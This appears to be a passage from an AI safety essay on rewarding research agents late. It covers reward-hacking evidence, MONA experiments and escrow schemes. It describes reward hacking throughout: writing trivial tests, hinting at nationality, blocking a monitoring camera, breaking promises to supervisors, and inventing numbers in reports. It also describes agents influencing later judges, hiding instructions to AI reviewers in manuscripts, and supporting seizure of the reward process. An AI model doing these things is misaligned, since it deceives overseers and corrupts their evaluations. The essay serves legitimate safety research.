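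The gap grew during reinforcement learning, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Honesty showed a similar pattern in one test, where the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, whether it broke the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early in training. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a different model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The gap was 86 points for that model, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

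This is direct evidence that beliefs about reward can change a model's conduct. But it concerns the grader of the current task, and there seems to be no direct evidence that a reward months or years away has the same effect. Experimenters could test this with the same method, by teaching one copy of the model that today's grader rewards striking results and an auditor in two years will reward accuracy, and teaching the other the reverse. They could then vary the auditor's delay to measure how quickly the later reward loses its influence.

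A late reward is also less likely to influence an agent that doubts it will receive it. Developers often test models in invented situations, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it highly plausible that a model would not believe even an honest offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes rules for companies that would make genuine offers believable. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests giving priority to deals that people can verifiably complete soon, without relying on long-term commitments, which would count against a reward due in two years.

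A model that responded to promises of distant reward could also be easier to bribe, because a business that wanted a favourable finding could make it a promise too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that models that pursue reward might respond to incentives from people outside the company that built them.

### Influence over later judges

The main objection to rewarding agents late is that an agent whose reward depends on distant events has reason to influence those events, including the later judge's verdict. In the earlier forecasting example, reviewers caught only one false claim in ten, so a claim with a 40% chance of being true had a 94% chance of being recorded as a survivor. If reviewers caught half of the false claims, that chance would fall to 70%. The agent could raise it back to 94% by making the claim far more reliable, with an 88% chance of being true,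 or by making the work so hard to check that reviewers again caught only one false claim in ten.

Vague wording, missing data and topics that nobody replicates would all make a claim less likely to be refuted by the verification time. An agent that also reviews papers could favour its own earlier conclusions, and its published text could end up in the training data of a model that later judges its work.

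The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a more serious version in *Scheming AIs*. If training rewards a model for what happens up to a month after it acts, a model that seeks reward has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. A two-year delay leaves much more time for such an attempt to succeed. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. By that definition, a whole research programme is one episode if a single late verdict settles its reward, and the agents in thousands of separate sessions could share an interest in that verdict.

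Training can reinforce this manipulation only if the agent tries it and is rewarded. When late verdicts are scarce, an agent would learn both manipulation and care slowly. An agent can also manipulate early rewards, on a smaller scale, by hiding instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript. Carlsmith also argues that late evidence is valuable because someone predicting an action's effects may miss harms that are obvious once they occur. The developer has to choose between a judge today who knows less and a later judge who will know more but whom the agent has had years to influence.

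### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose making training short-sighted and leaving the foresight to an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that increase the sum of present and future rewards. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) considers only one step at a time:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer can think as far ahead as it likes but must not use the actual outcome of the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

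The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a simple simulated grid.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Write tests so simple that bad code passes | Lower training reward, but better code on withheld tests |
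| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide from the new version | Hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | The agent pushed in one box |

The coding task is the closest to research. *MONA three month later*, by MONA's developers, describes it as a stand-in for work such as research, where people may rely on the agent itself to specify how to evaluate its results.

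In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent went back to hinting at nationality, even though its training was still short-sighted. Approval based on whether a claim survives could fail in the same way. According to the follow-up, a very accurate forecast, for example from a prediction market, would also restore the incentive. Traders who expected a trick to work would raise the forecast, and the agent would get a higher reward for preparing the trick.

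MONA also gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot see, and almost by definition its agents receive less of the reward that ordinary training maximises. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer might also have withheld approval from Copernicus. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that needs only one step, such as inventing a number in the final report. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct most reward hacking.

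*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. Heath first confirmed from the original team's released data that agents in the grid task hacked the reward 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent still never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% in the original. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million, so it may have learned too little to do either.

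### Three uses for a late verdict

A late verdict can determine the agent's reward or whether the developer keeps credit held in escrow, or it can improve the check that future agents face.

The main advantage of a late reward is that a developer could credit ideas like Copernicus's, which fail the early check, and then train a successor to produce more of them. But such training needs far more verdicts than science produces. Si and colleagues scored 256 ideas in each of 40 rounds, 10,240 in all, and the SCORE programme's 274 replicated claims would have been enough for only one round. The developer would also face the problems of old policies and credit assignment, and would give agents a reason to influence the judge.

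If the developer's credit is held in escrow, nobody needs to find out what a model values. A company usually outlasts its models, wants money and can sign a contract. It also decides how to train its agents, how thoroughly to check their work and which results to announce, so it can respond to a possible loss in ways an agent cannot. But much of the credit never enters escrow. If an announcement attracts $10 million of investment and the escrow holds $100,000, the company risks only about 1% of what it gains. The incentive to influence later judges also passes to the company, which controls the logs they need. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring an independent judge and a copy of the logs on the first day. Executives' response to clawbacks suggests that companies would also look for kinds of exaggeration the contract did not cover.

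Developers can also use late verdicts to improve the check while still rewarding agents immediately. If many claims later fail because agents reported the best of several random seeds, the developer can require a fresh seed for every new claim. That requirement then applies to thousands of attempts, including those by models that did not exist when the original claims were made. An agent gains nothing from influencing the later verdict on its own claim, because that verdict no longer affects its reward.

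The improved check will still lag behind new kinds of failure, and agents will learn to satisfy it. This is especially risky if the check is a model that predicts which claims will last, since the software in the replication forecasting challenge was right only about 63% of the time in its second round. A required rerun or a complete log is harder to exploit than a prediction. Some incentive to avoid scrutiny also remains across generations, because a developer who keeps whichever training methods produce the most surviving claims may favour methods that produce claims nobody examines. Replicating a random sample of claims would make this less likely.

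Escrow and better checks work well together, because a company that could lose credit later has a reason to pay for stricter checks now, and its agents can learn from those checks immediately. To find sound ideas that failed the check, a developer would also have to keep a sample of rejected work and reassess it as new evidence arrived.
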